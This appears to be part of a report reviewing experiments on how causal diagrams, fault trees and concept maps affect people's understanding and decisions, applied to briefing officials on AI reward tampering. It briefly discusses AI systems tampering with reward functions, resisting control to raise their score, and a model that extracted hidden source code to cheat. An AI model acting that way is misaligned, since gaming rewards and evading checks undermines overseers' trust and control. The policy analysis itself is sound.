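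Easterday and colleagues suggest asking learners for three separate answers: what follows from the diagram, what they believe themselves, and what they conclude from both. Learners could also add arrows for their own beliefs. The researchers proposed this for teaching software, but someone giving a briefing could do it on paper. The study had only seven participants, too few to establish how common any of these errors are.

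### The same information in words

Corter and colleagues made a fairer comparison between diagrams and text. They gave 172 online volunteers nine cause-and-effect links among five variables labelled with letters. Some saw the links as a line of text, some as a vertical list and some as a diagram. Everyone then had to list all the ways in which one variable could affect another.

Half of the people with the diagram got the whole answer right, compared with 43% of those with the line of text and 24% of those with the vertical list. People who made mistakes usually left out a route, and longer routes were more likely to be missed. The diagram's advantage was two percentage points for the direct link, five points for routes with two or three arrows, and 17 points for the only route with four. In a second experiment with 212 people and a new set of links, 52% of those with a conventional left-to-right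 diagram got the whole answer right, compared with about 40% of those with text. The advantage no longer rose steadily with length. It was nine points for routes with three arrows and four points for those with four.

These figures probably understate the benefit of diagrams, because more than a quarter of the people given text drew a diagram for themselves. Even so, the figures suggest that the small reward-tampering diagram is unlikely to help much. Each of its two routes has only two arrows, and people given text did nearly as well on routes of that length. The full version, which shows separate moments in time, has longer routes, so it could save readers more searching, but it also has more notation to learn.

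Mason, who had worked on those experiments, ran five more for the thesis, with situations in mind such as a climatologist presenting findings to a legislator. The participants were again online volunteers, and in most of the experiments around half or more had taken at most a couple of statistics courses. The diagram or text stayed on the screen throughout each experiment, so participants didn't have to remember it.

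The fourth and fifth experiments each had 215 participants and used letters for the variables. In the fourth, people with diagrams scored an average of 2.0 out of 3, and people with text scored 1.5. In the fifth, the averages were 1.8 and 1.1, and most of the advantage came from the question about routes. When people only had to list the causes or effects of a variable, those with diagrams did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

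### Real names and missing arrowheads

Mason's first experiment is more discouraging for anyone planning a briefing, because diagrams helped only when the variables were letters. With letters, people scored 2.6 out of four with a diagram and 1.7 with text. The real-world version concerned veterans, with arrows linking combat, injury, psychological distress, exercise, smoking and early death. In that version, people scored 1.5 with a diagram and 1.6 with text.

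A programming error probably made this result look worse than it was. Everyone saw a question about the causes of one variable just before a similarly worded question about the effects of another, and many people answered the second as if it were also about causes. Eighteen people with the real-world diagram made this mistake, compared with 17 in the other three groups combined. On the questions about routes and causes, readers of the real-world diagram did a little better than readers of the matching text. When Mason left out the faulty question, diagrams still helped more with letters than with real names. Real names therefore seem to reduce the advantage of diagrams, but may not eliminate it.

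Mason suggests that familiar content encourages people to read a diagram quickly and intuitively, so they stop before finding everything. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the errors, which were mostly omissions. An alignment diagram for officials will have real names on it, so officials who already understand how a system earns reward by doing its task might find that route and stop looking for others.

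In the next two experiments, Mason replaced the arrowheads with the word "affects". The first experiment put the word in the middle of each line. Scores fell from 2.6 out of four to 0.3, far below those for plain text, because people read each line as working in both directions. The second put the word at the end of the line, where an arrowhead would be, and admitted only people who had passed a short test on the direction of the links. This reduced the errors, but people still did better with arrowheads (2.1 out of three) than with words (1.6), and the most common mistake was still to read the links in both directions.

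These results are a reason to keep the arrowheads when simplifying a CID, and to put any verbs beside them instead of replacing them. They are also a reason not to expect too much of captions, since some participants broke the rule a few minutes after showing that they understood it.

Special conventions can cause even more trouble. In *Bugs and Biases*, Corter, Rho and colleagues studied diagrams of computer networks in which several machines are attached to one line. By convention, this means that every machine connects directly to every other. Between about a third and two-fifths of the 128 people whose answers they analysed mistakenly chose routes that passed through each machine in turn. Newcomers to CIDs must likewise learn a special convention to read the dotted information links.

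Diagrams also didn't help people recognize that a correlation could come from a shared cause. For example, if more capable AI systems attracted more audits and also tampered more often, audits and tampering might rise together even if neither caused the other. An official who saw only the audits and the tampering might conclude that one caused the other. In Mason's fourth experiment, participants had to explain a correlation between two variables that shared a cause. When the two had no direct link, 58% of participants found the shared cause. When one also affected the other directly, only 32% did, apparently because they stopped at the first explanation. Overall, 45% of people with diagrams found the shared cause, compared with 42% of people with text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants also wrongly thought that a shared effect could explain the correlation.

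### Learning that lasts without the diagram

A person who answers well with a diagram on the screen may remember little of it later. McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning*, tested what people learned from a science text about causes and effects. Later summaries of the paper report different results, apparently because they describe different comparisons. Corter and colleagues write that adding a diagram to the text improved memory and comprehension of the causal relationships, especially the difficult ones. Mason writes that a diagram and three pages of text produced equal results, which suggests that the diagram replaced the text in that comparison. Both results are fairly favourable to diagrams, the second because a diagram takes less time to study than three pages of text.

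An extra diagram also gives people a second look at the material, and repetition alone helps memory. Ortegren, Serra and England argue that a diagram may sometimes be worth no more than one repetition of the text, according to the Psychonomic Society's *A picture is worth a thousand words*. In a 2009 study that addressed this problem, McCrudden and two co-authors had some students reread the text, some study a list of the causal steps and some study a diagram of them. The list and the diagram worked about equally well, and both were better than rereading. So the benefit seems to have come from setting out the causal steps explicitly, whether in a list or a diagram. The steps formed a single chain, however, and the researchers thought that a more complex structure might give a different result. The two-line briefing version of the tampering diagram is already close to a list.

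A much larger body of research covers concept maps, which are looser diagrams whose lines can mean anything from "causes" to "is part of". Nesbit and Adesope (2006), in *Learning With Concept and Knowledge Maps*, combined 55 studies with 5,818 participants and found that the maps generally improved retention, though the benefit ranged from small to large depending on how students used the maps and what the comparison group did. Schroeder, Nesbit and colleagues (2018), in *Studying and Constructing Concept Maps*, combined 142 comparisons and found an average benefit of 0.58 standard deviations, with 0.43 for studying a finished map and 0.72 for making one. At those averages, studying a map would move an average student up to about the 67th percentile of the comparison group, and making one would move them to about the 76th.

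These averages agree with the Carnegie Mellon experiment, where students who drew their own diagrams did best once the aids were removed. But the two averages mostly come from different studies with different subjects and comparison groups, and drawing a map may take longer than reading one. Concept maps also teach the content of a subject, and their readers don't have to remember that a missing line is a claim, as readers of a CID do. Success with concept maps is therefore little evidence of whether people can learn the rules of a CID.

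Mason describes a 1999 study by Gobert and Clement in which some students drew diagrams of a text while others wrote summaries of it. The students who drew did better afterwards, including on questions about causes. Both groups had to work on the material, so extra effort alone is less likely to explain the difference.

Argument diagrams show how evidence supports a claim, so they are closer to the CAE diagrams used for safety cases than to CIDs. Barstow, Fazio and colleagues randomly assigned undergraduates in research methods courses to write a paper with or without a diagramming tool. Students with the tool wrote more about the relevance and validity of the studies they cited, and were more likely to argue for a suitably "risky" hypothesis. Some of these gains seemed to carry over to a later paper the students wrote, which did not require the tool. An earlier paper from the same group,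 *The Impacts of Domain-General vs. Domain-Specific Diagramming Tools on Writing* (2016), notes that most research on argument diagrams only compares using them with not using them. That comparison can't show which features of the diagram help, or whether another exercise of the same length would work as well.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest gain in this group. Students in a university seminar mapped the arguments in academic texts, and their scores on logical reasoning questions from the admission test for American law schools improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group. The test contained no diagrams, so the students had learned something they could use elsewhere. But they had chosen the seminar rather than being randomly assigned to it, and they also had discussion, feedback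 and months of practice. The result therefore supports a course built around diagrams, but can't be credited to the diagrams alone.

### What briefings and courses need

An official in a briefing usually has the page in front of them and a question to answer, so the relevant evidence is about performance with the diagram in view. That evidence favours a correct diagram prepared by someone else. The diagram is most likely to help when the official has to trace long routes or combine conflicting claims. Asking the official to draw one during the meeting would probably waste time, since the Carnegie Mellon students who drew diagrams did no better, while drawing, than those who had text. An official who must explain the risk to a committee a week later, without the page, needs something closer to a lesson.

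The case for drawing is much better in a course, where worse performance at first is acceptable if students learn more by the end. But students need feedback, because a small mistake can ruin a whole diagram. In the think-aloud study, one student drew a mostly good diagram of the obesity dispute but mislabelled two arrows. Anyone who relied on that diagram would have got only 20% of the answers right.

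In *Policy World*, Easterday describes a teaching game he later built around drawing causal diagrams. According to Northwestern University's *Teaching Policy With AI and Video Games*, players search articles for evidence about a policy, pick out the causal claims and identify the kind of evidence behind each one. They then draw a diagram, weigh the evidence across all the claims and advise a senator. Because the designers have already marked where the claims are and how they fit together, the software can help players who get stuck. A course on alignment could use the same sequence, but its teachers would first have to agree on which arrows are correct, which is harder when researchers dispute them.

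Teachers also have to find out what students mean by their arrows. In *Students do not always mean what we think they mean*, Stephens, Roderick and colleagues (2023) developed a way of questioning school students about unexpected causal patterns in their models to bring out the reasoning behind them. A teacher who marks an odd arrow as wrong without asking about it could miss a sensible idea that the student didn't know how to draw.

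Longer training may overcome some of the problems that remained after 15 minutes. In *Teaching the Normative Theory of Causal Reasoning*, Scheines, Easterday and Danks describe four pilot studies with students who had spent about a month learning to use causal graphs in a course on causation and social policy. The students chose experiments and decided which graphs fitted the results. The researchers concluded that students could quickly learn to be, or at least appear to be, "quite rational", but cautioned that the results are not directly comparable with those from untrained people.

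After almost a decade of teaching the subject to hundreds of students, they had found that the hardest thing to teach was how to turn a messy situation into a sensible set of variables. The experiments with ready-made diagrams don't test this skill, because the researchers chose the nodes. Newcomers to alignment would need this skill to notice that a company's diagram had merged the reward function into a larger node.

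## Experiments on choosing what to do

Someone who reads a diagram correctly still has to decide what to do about the problem, such as whether to isolate a reward function or pay for outside audits. Psychologists have tested similar choices by giving people a causal diagram and a list of options. The choices were about diets, savings, diabetes and, in one case, horses' hooves. None were about AI. The computer scientist Samantha Kleinberg and the psychologist Jessecae Marsh worked on most of these experiments, so there is little independent replication.

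### Weight and diabetes

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,718 online workers to advise Jane, a new student who wants to avoid gaining weight. She could walk for half an hour every weekend, eat a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of a change in weight. A third of the participants saw only the question, a third also saw a short text about what affects weight, and a third saw the question and a diagram with the same content as the text.

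Causal information made participants' choices worse in either format. With no extra information, 88.8% chose the diet, which was the right answer, compared with 82.7% of those given the text and 80.1% of those given the diagram. Both falls were statistically significant, but the difference between text and diagram was not. Participants' opinions of the diagram did not predict how well they used it. Those who called it helpful were right 80.7% of the time, and the few who said it hadn't affected their answer were right 86.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking officials whether they found a diagram useful would therefore probably be a poor test of it.

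A question about type 2 diabetes gave the opposite result. Bob, who is newly diagnosed and wants to avoid needing insulin, is meeting friends at a fast food restaurant. The best option was to order a grilled chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, because it covers both diet and exercise. Among people without diabetes, a simple diagram raised the share who chose this option from 69.9% to 86.6%.

Only 23 participants had type 2 diabetes. Of these, eight of the 13 who saw no diagram chose correctly (61.5%), compared with five of the ten who saw one (50%). In such a small group, the difference could easily be chance. This experiment therefore provides too little evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that people with experience "do worse" with causal information. The better evidence of harm comes from the weight question, where the researchers assumed that nearly everyone had some experience.

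They then repeated both questions with new participants and also asked how confident people were. The effects on accuracy were much the same, and confidence moved in the same direction. On the weight question, the diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident from 82.6% to 69.5%. On the diabetes question, among people without diabetes, it raised that share from 41.7% to 68.8%.

This is mildly reassuring, since the diagram did not make people more confident in worse answers. But on the weight question, confidence was a less reliable sign of a correct answer among people who saw the diagram. Among very confident people, 18% of those with the diagram were wrong, compared with 8.5% of those without it. Someone giving a briefing could not safely assume that confident listeners had understood the diagram.

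### Knowing a subject and feeling informed about it

The contrast between weight and diabetes suggests that diagrams help with unfamiliar subjects and do harm with familiar ones. In a fourth experiment, Zheng and colleagues tried to find out what "familiar" means by measuring whether people had experience of a subject, how much they knew about it, and how much they thought they knew compared with others their age.

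Some of the questions were about invented situations, such as robots that make music when they see certain colours, so participants could have no prior beliefs about them. People answered 81% of these correctly with a diagram and 79% with text. On two realistic questions, about retirement savings and preventing diabetes, the figures were 65% and 58%. The participants could evidently use causal diagrams, and the researchers attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of combining a diagram with existing knowledge. The realistic questions may also have been harder.

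The savings question is better evidence because it had a control group without causal information. In that group, 70.3% chose correctly, compared with 58.0% of those given a text or diagram. This difference didn't depend on whether people had ever managed a retirement plan. On diabetes prevention, a diagram raised accuracy among people without the disease from 68.9% to 74.7%, but the gain was not statistically significant. So the large benefit on the question about Bob did not clearly extend even to another question about the same disease.

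People were also poor judges of what they knew. Their ratings of their own financial knowledge were unrelated to their scores on a finance quiz, and those who rated their knowledge of diabetes highly did slightly worse on a diabetes quiz. Actual and perceived knowledge may have opposite effects on choices. In *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025) found that people who knew more about diabetes made better decisions about managing it, while those who thought they knew more made worse ones. Simpler diagrams led to better choices whatever people knew beforehand.

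One possible remedy is to have people check their knowledge before they see the diagram. In *Tell me something I don't know* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2020), participants rated their knowledge of diabetes or took a test on it before making decisions about the disease. Causal information made people less accurate without this step, and reassessing their knowledge improved their decisions. But participants in the retirement savings experiment also rated their knowledge first, and causal information still made them less accurate. A short quiz would be easy to add before a briefing, but the evidence that it would help is mixed.

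Diagrams don't always harm people with real expertise either. Romy Müller's *Treating symptoms or root causes* cites a 2013 study in which diagrams of mental disorders helped both practising clinicians and novices look for more informative symptoms. The task was to gather evidence for a diagnosis, and the clinicians may have had less trouble fitting the diagrams to what they already knew.

### What people add to a diagram

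In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes, and had them explain their choices. Each question came with a causal diagram, a causal text or no extra information, assigned at random. Accuracy was 61.6% with no extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Again, text and diagrams did not differ significantly.

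The researchers deliberately reused two scenarios in which causal information had already made choices worse, so these figures don't show how diagrams affect choices in general. The experiment is better evidence of how the harm arises than of how common it is.

Participants' explanations show that they used their own beliefs and preferences as well as the information they were given. One participant chose exercise because "we're overmedicating people". Two others considered how much effort a healthy diet takes, and one called it "the hardest thing to do" and the other "one of the easier options". Someone else thought that spreading savings across many kinds of investment would increase the risk because the investments would be harder to keep track of.

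The last of these is a mistake, but the others are not obviously unreasonable. A good adviser would consider whether Jane could keep to a diet, even though the diagram has no node for that. The scoring counted only whether people chose the option the researchers considered correct. By the same standard, an official would be marked wrong for rejecting a safety measure because no agency could enforce it, if the diagram left out enforcement.

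Even so, the extra information seems to have disrupted reasoning that otherwise worked. People who drew on their knowledge, experience or sense of what was practical tended to choose correctly when they had no causal information, but such reasoning was no longer associated with correct answers when they had a diagram. People with a diagram did best if they said they had relied on it alone. A text led to worse choices if it partly matched people's beliefs, and the researchers suggest that partial agreement is the hardest case because people then have to reconcile two accounts instead of accepting or ignoring one.

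This explanation fits the student in the Carnegie Mellon study who read an arrow backwards to keep a belief she already held. The explanation is still tentative because the links between reasoning and accuracy are correlations based on one researcher's coding of written comments, and the study did not measure what people knew.

### Smaller diagrams

The diagrams in the 2020 experiments included causes that were irrelevant to the best answer. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested whether this was the problem. For questions about weight, their full diagram was a simplified version of the British government's obesity map, and each small diagram showed only the part that led to the designated answer. They also wrote questions on 12 other topics, from buying a house to persuading a friend to vote, each with a full diagram of 12 nodes. In their third round of experiments, they kept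 the full diagrams and coloured the relevant part orange.

| Questions | No diagram | Full diagram | Relevant part only | Relevant part highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (first experiment) | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% | – |
| 12 topics (second) | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | – |
| Weight (third) | 65.4% | 61.5% | – | 75.7% |
| 12 topics (third) | 65.8% | 65.1% | – | 81.1% |
| 12 topics (fourth) | 54.0% | 58.6% | 74.6% | – |

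People never did significantly better with the full diagrams than with no diagram, but they did better with the small ones every time, by 13 to 21 percentage points. Highlighting worked about as well on the 12 topics, although its advantage over no diagram was not quite statistically significant on weight. This suggests that people mainly had trouble finding the relevant part of the diagram. If they had mainly struggled to combine the diagram with their own beliefs, highlighting should have helped less, because it left all the information in place.

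The fourth experiment also tested how much extra information people could handle. The researchers added two nodes and two arrows to each small diagram, chosen to count against one of the wrong answers. For example, one question was about Erica, who is raising money online for her cat's surgery. The additions showed that public recognition encourages giving, which should have ruled out making all donations anonymous. But across the 12 topics, accuracy fell from 74.6% with the small diagrams to 63.3% with the expanded ones, which was not significantly better than with no diagram.

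That result counts against adding the false-data route to the four-box briefing diagram. But the harm was smaller in the fifth experiment, where 800 people chose how much information they wanted before each question. Those who picked the small diagram were right 80.2% of the time and those who picked the slightly larger one 77.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who wanted a little more detail may have been better able to use it.

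People sometimes misjudged what they needed. In about a fifth of cases they asked for no diagram, and those people were right only 64.6% of the time. This group was also the most confident, although the researchers asked about confidence only at the end.

With a small diagram, people with some postgraduate education were right 65% of the time, compared with 78% or 79% for people with less education. Without a diagram, they did about as well as everyone else. This matters for briefings, since many officials and their advisers have postgraduate degrees. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and can only guess at the reason. One possibility is that these people trusted a small diagram less because they expected it to leave things out.

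Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg (2023), in *Quantifying the Utility of Complexity and Feedback Loops in Causal Models*, looked for a size at which diagrams become too large to use. They gave 598 people diagrams with 2 to 11 nodes. Accuracy fell gradually from 76% with the smallest diagrams to 70% with the largest. Everyone in the experiment had a diagram, so it can't show whether the largest diagrams were better than no diagram.

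Accuracy depended on feedback loops as well as the number of nodes. In a second experiment with 797 people, accuracy was 74% with diagrams that had a feedback loop and 69% with diagrams of the same size without one. The researchers suggest that a loop may prompt people to think about the system as a whole. Causal influence diagrams don't allow loops, so they would need extra nodes to show the same feedback.

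Few designers of such diagrams seem to have checked whether anyone can use them. Korshakova and colleagues reviewed 234 papers from major AI conferences on methods for extracting causal diagrams from data and found none that tested whether the diagrams helped a person do a task.

### Better choices or steering?

All these experiments on size share a weakness. The researchers chose the correct answer first and then built the small diagram around it. One of the questions in Korshakova and colleagues' study is about Jay, who works more than 60 hours a week and neglects his family. The smallest diagram has two nodes, with an arrow from "delegation" to effective time management. The correct option is to hire more employees and "delegate technical tasks". A participant could match "delegation" to "delegate" without thinking about causes, which would be harder with 11 nodes to search.

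The gain from a small diagram could therefore come from better reasoning or from a hint. One question in the first *Less is more* experiment helps separate these explanations because it had no single correct answer. In it, Daniel wants to lose weight and spends his weekends watching television and cooking. The small diagram showed a causal chain from food advertisements to diet to weight. Daniel could act on the direct cause by adding vegetables to his recipes, or on the root cause by fast-forwarding through the commercials.

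| Choice for Daniel | No diagram | Full diagram | Small diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add vegetables | 96% | 85% | 55% |
| Skip the commercials | 1% | 12% | 44% |

The small diagram made skipping the commercials a popular choice, though almost nobody had thought it was the best option without a diagram. If commercials do harm only through the chain shown, skipping them is probably a weaker choice than improving Daniel's diet. Suppose each arrow in the chain works 80% of the time. Improving his diet then succeeds 80% of the time, but skipping the commercials has to work through both arrows, so it succeeds only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Commercials might do more harm through other routes, but the small diagram didn't show any.

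Kleinberg and Marsh accept that neither answer is correct and describe the effect as "steering people toward more distal causes". They suggest that cutting a chain out of a larger diagram makes its first node look like the root of the whole problem. Highlighting the chain in the full diagram had a similar effect, and 33% of people chose to skip the commercials, compared with 3% of those without a diagram. A diagram can have this effect even if all its arrows are correct.

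Steering doesn't explain all the results, because small diagrams evidently also make the relevant path easier to find. The first experiment included questions about an invented dance contest in which some aliens make others dance faster or slower. The correct answers followed from the diagram alone, so people had to use the arrows to find them. They got 81% right with a small diagram and 63% with the full one. On topics like diet, where the designated answer often agrees with good medical advice, leading more people to that answer is also an improvement, even if some of them were only following a hint.

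A small diagram would also make the wrong option easier to find if whoever prepared it didn't know the best answer or had an interest in a particular one. Korshakova and colleagues recommend the smallest diagram "if the goal is to influence a specific choice". That is useful advice for a health campaign, but it gives legislators a reason to be wary of such diagrams. A fairer experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give different groups small diagrams built around different options, including some poor ones. If each group mostly chose the option in its own diagram, the diagrams would be steering people rather than helping them judge.

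### Root causes and quick fixes

Müller's experiment used options that were harder to tell apart. It was about trimming horses' hooves, which none of the 47 participants had done before. In one of its five problems, part of a hoof has grown too long and acts as a lever, which tears the hoof open and lets in an infection called thrush. Disinfecting the hoof treats the symptom, but the infection soon comes back unless the overgrown part, which is the cause, is trimmed. A third kind of option acts even earlier in the causal chain, on a different part of the hoof, so it looks unrelated to the problem. Other options did nothing or made things worse.

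After watching a 12-minute video about hooves, participants worked through all five problems, each with a different amount of causal information. The simplest diagrams had only an arrow or a blocking line, showing whether the option would worsen or relieve the problem. More detailed diagrams added either the main mechanism or every step in the causal chain. The fullest had 18 to 20 nodes, including background conditions such as damp ground, with the steps for the chosen option highlighted.

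| Causal information | Fix the symptom | Treat a nearby cause | Treat an earlier, distant cause | Useless or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 31.9% | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Helps or harms | 38.3% | 59.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Main mechanism | 46.8% | 42.6% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Every step | 46.8% | 34.0% | 19.1% | 0% |
| Every step, with background | 46.8% | 29.8% | 23.4% | 0% |

Five of the 47 participants chose a useless or harmful option when they had no causal information, but nobody did when they had a diagram of any kind. Showing how each option worked had little effect on how many people preferred the quick fix, which was to treat the symptom. With every step shown, 22 participants still thought this was best, compared with 25 without causal information.

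Quick fixes were least common among people who saw the simplest diagrams, but only four fewer people chose them than with the fuller diagrams. Müller did not test the differences in choices statistically, so they are weak evidence that explaining the mechanisms made anyone choose worse. Support for the distant cause rose more noticeably, from two people to 11. The extra detail seems to have persuaded people that an odd-looking option could work, but most of those who changed their minds would otherwise have treated a nearby cause.

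Some participants said afterwards that they had mainly checked for an arrow or a blocking line. Others had chosen the one-step option because it seemed the most direct. Müller suggests that people may also have preferred disinfectant because it resembles the problem, or because its effect seemed more certain. The diagrams showed how an overgrown hoof causes infection in general, but nothing confirmed that this horse had one.

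Choosing the quick fix, disinfectant, was not clearly a mistake, since an infected hoof may need disinfecting whatever else is done. Participants had to pick a single best option, so the experiment could not distinguish those who thought disinfectant was enough from those who thought it was the most urgent step.

The study qualifies the finding that simpler diagrams are better. Müller points out that many of the wrong options in the earlier experiments were implausible, such as getting takeaway pizza to lose weight. People only had to find the node that matched the one sensible option, so extra nodes could only make this harder. In the hoof experiment, several options helped, and they differed in the steps that a simpler diagram leaves out. People chose the earliest cause most often when they were shown the largest diagrams.

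The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. In Daniel's case, the small diagram drew attention to the root cause because it isolated a chain. The simplest hoof diagrams had no chain, so they could not show which option acted earliest. Perhaps a visible chain matters more than the number of nodes. The largest hoof diagrams also highlighted the relevant steps, and highlighting had already made large diagrams easier to use in *Less is more*. But participants rated all the helpful options slightly lower when they saw the background conditions in these diagrams.

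A small diagram therefore seems suitable when an official only has to understand why one measure would help. To compare several plausible measures, the official may need a larger diagram that shows where each one acts, though the evidence for this is one experiment with 47 people.

### Reward tampering as a half-familiar subject

We can only infer how far these findings apply to reward tampering. In one respect, most officials are like people without diabetes or people who have never trimmed a hoof. Few have ever had to secure a reward function, so a diagram could give them information they lack. The hoof experiment suggests that it might at least help them reject measures that would have no effect.

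But officials will also have beliefs about AI from films, novels and news stories, and some will feel well informed. For them, the savings question is a closer comparison, because causal information made people's choices worse there even if they had no experience of retirement plans. Officials' beliefs may also only partly match the diagram. An official may already expect an AI system to resist control, but think it would do so because it is hostile or wants to survive. In the diagram, the system resists because tampering would raise its score. The official would agree with the diagram about the danger but not about the cause, and the two explanations lead to different remedies. If partial agreement is the hardest case, as the 2025 study suggests, this could be a common problem.

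A diagram would most likely help officials who recognise that they know little about the subject. It would probably help those who feel sure of it less, and perhaps even make their choices worse. The person giving the briefing could tell the two groups apart by asking officials beforehand how an AI system might come to tamper with its reward.

The results on steering probably apply more directly to AI risk, because small diagrams influenced choices about both dieting and dancing aliens. A company that has isolated its reward function could show a committee a diagram with only that route to tampering, making isolation look like a complete answer. A group that wants slower AI development could draw a chain from competition between companies to weak security to tampering, making competition look like the root cause. Every arrow in both diagrams could be correct, and both diagrams would count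 as successes by the standard of most of these experiments, because each would lead more people to the answer its makers intended.

When METR caught a model extracting hidden source code, an obvious quick fix would have been to hide the code better. That could be necessary, but it would leave the model with the same incentive to cheat in another way. Müller's results suggest that many people would still prefer such a fix after seeing a diagram of the underlying incentive. It may be better to ask officials separately what to do now and what would stop the problem from coming back.

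To compare isolation, audits and a change in training, officials would probably need one diagram that includes all three, with each highlighted in turn as in the hoof experiment. But highlighting may not be enough when the subject is unfamiliar. On the questions about dancing aliens, people got 62% right with a highlighted diagram and 56% without the highlighting, a difference that was not statistically significant.

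Real policy choices also differ from all these tasks in ways that could make diagrams more or less useful. The participants worked alone, usually for half an hour or less, and nothing depended on their answers. Officials can take advice and ask for a second diagram from someone who disagrees with the first. They also have to consider costs, legal powers and the chance that a measure will fail, none of which these experiments scored.

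## Missing branches, overconfidence and persuasion

Small diagrams can steer people towards what they show and may lead people to neglect what they leave out, even if nobody intended that. Suppose a committee receives the four-box briefing diagram, in which an AI system can raise its score either by doing its task or by changing the scoring rule. All the arrows are correct, but the diagram has no box for the developers who wrote the rule, the monitoring that might catch the system changing it, or the commercial incentive to deploy the system before anyone has checked.

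Specialists can reasonably leave these things out, because none of them affects whether a path runs from the system's action through the scoring rule to its score. The committee is asking the broader question of what would make tampering rarer or less harmful, and the missing boxes probably matter a great deal to the answer. No experiment appears to have tested whether officials would notice the gaps, and the closest evidence concerns other subjects (cars, grey hair and imaginary machines).

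### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, drew a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, and two other groups saw trees that lacked three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch on their tree.

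Removing a branch from the tree doesn't change how often cars fail for that reason. Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, the ignition or mischief. Students whose tree lacked those branches should therefore have put about 39 more failures per 100 under "all other problems", but they put only about six more there.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" if the whole missing share had moved |
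|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved 16% of the missing share to "other" in one version and 28% in the second. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when other branches were removed. They did this even though the instructions warned that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". A caption saying that a tampering diagram leaves out other factors would be a similar warning, and probably wouldn't be enough on its own.

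The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account of the work, describes them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The mechanics' figures look somewhat better than that, since they moved 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students given the same pruned tree. But they still left more than half of it unmoved, and only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one.

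A second study by the same researchers replicated the result. It also found that people with a pruned tree thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower, so the missing branches affected their view of the total risk as well as its causes.

None of these estimates is known to be right, because the researchers compared the groups with each other and not with breakdown records. The full tree may have led people to overestimate the faults it named. As some evidence of this, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. Similarly, a tampering diagram with separate boxes for changing the scoring rule and for falsifying its data could make tampering seem more common than a diagram with a single box for both.

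### Why people overlook missing causes

One explanation for the car result is availability, the tendency to judge things as common if examples come easily to mind. People think of fewer ignition faults when the tree has no ignition branch. Another explanation is that the categories are ambiguous. Without a branch for the starting system, somebody might count a bad connection to the starter motor as a battery problem, which would be a different way to classify the fault more than a mistake about cars. People may also have trusted whoever drew the tree to include the main causes, in which case it was sensible to leave little for "other".

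Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed which causes people came up with and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a widespread problem, and ambiguity added to it when a tree's designers couldn't make the categories clear. Credibility explained none of the effect. So warning the committee that a diagram comes from an interested party may make its members more suspicious without helping them think of any of the missing causes.

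*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found, as the figures for mechanics suggest, that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough. In another of its experiments, people listed reasons for the fault, and those who listed fewer gave a larger share to "all other problems". A long list was harder to produce, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such faults were rare. People who knew little were swayed by how easy the task felt, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Someone briefing newcomers might therefore do better to ask for two things the diagram leaves out than for ten.

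Suppose that better monitoring or a slower release would have prevented 40 of every 100 tampering incidents. If the committee members treated the four-box diagram as the students in the car study treated the first pruned tree, they would attribute only about six of those 40 incidents to "other causes" and the remaining 34 to the system and its scoring rule. They might then spend too much on isolating the rule and too little on monitoring.

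Every branch missing from the car trees was a cause of failure, so removing branches made failure seem less likely. The tampering diagram, by contrast, omits both monitoring, which would lower the risk, and the incentive to deploy, which would raise it. The diagram could therefore leave the committee either too worried or not worried enough.

Engineers overlook causes too. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the cables that controlled the plant's safety systems were not kept apart. A diagram showing five separate cooling systems would have looked reassuring. A tampering diagram could likewise show isolation and monitoring as independent safeguards when both depend on the same computers.

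Another of their cases concerns how people react to a safety measure. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also gave people a false sense of security and encouraged building on the flood plain. Each flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss was higher than before. If AI developers responded to a well-protected reward function by giving their systems more freedom, the protection could help less than it seemed to, and a diagram with no box for developers can't show this effect.

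A fuller diagram may not need much detail. Slovic and colleagues report that people who saw only the name of a branch could estimate fairly accurately how troublesome it would look with all its faults listed. Adding one box labelled "developers and monitoring" might therefore help nearly as much as drawing the whole company. Adding one box is also safer than adding six, because extra nodes made people's choices worse in some of the experiments on weight and other everyday topics.

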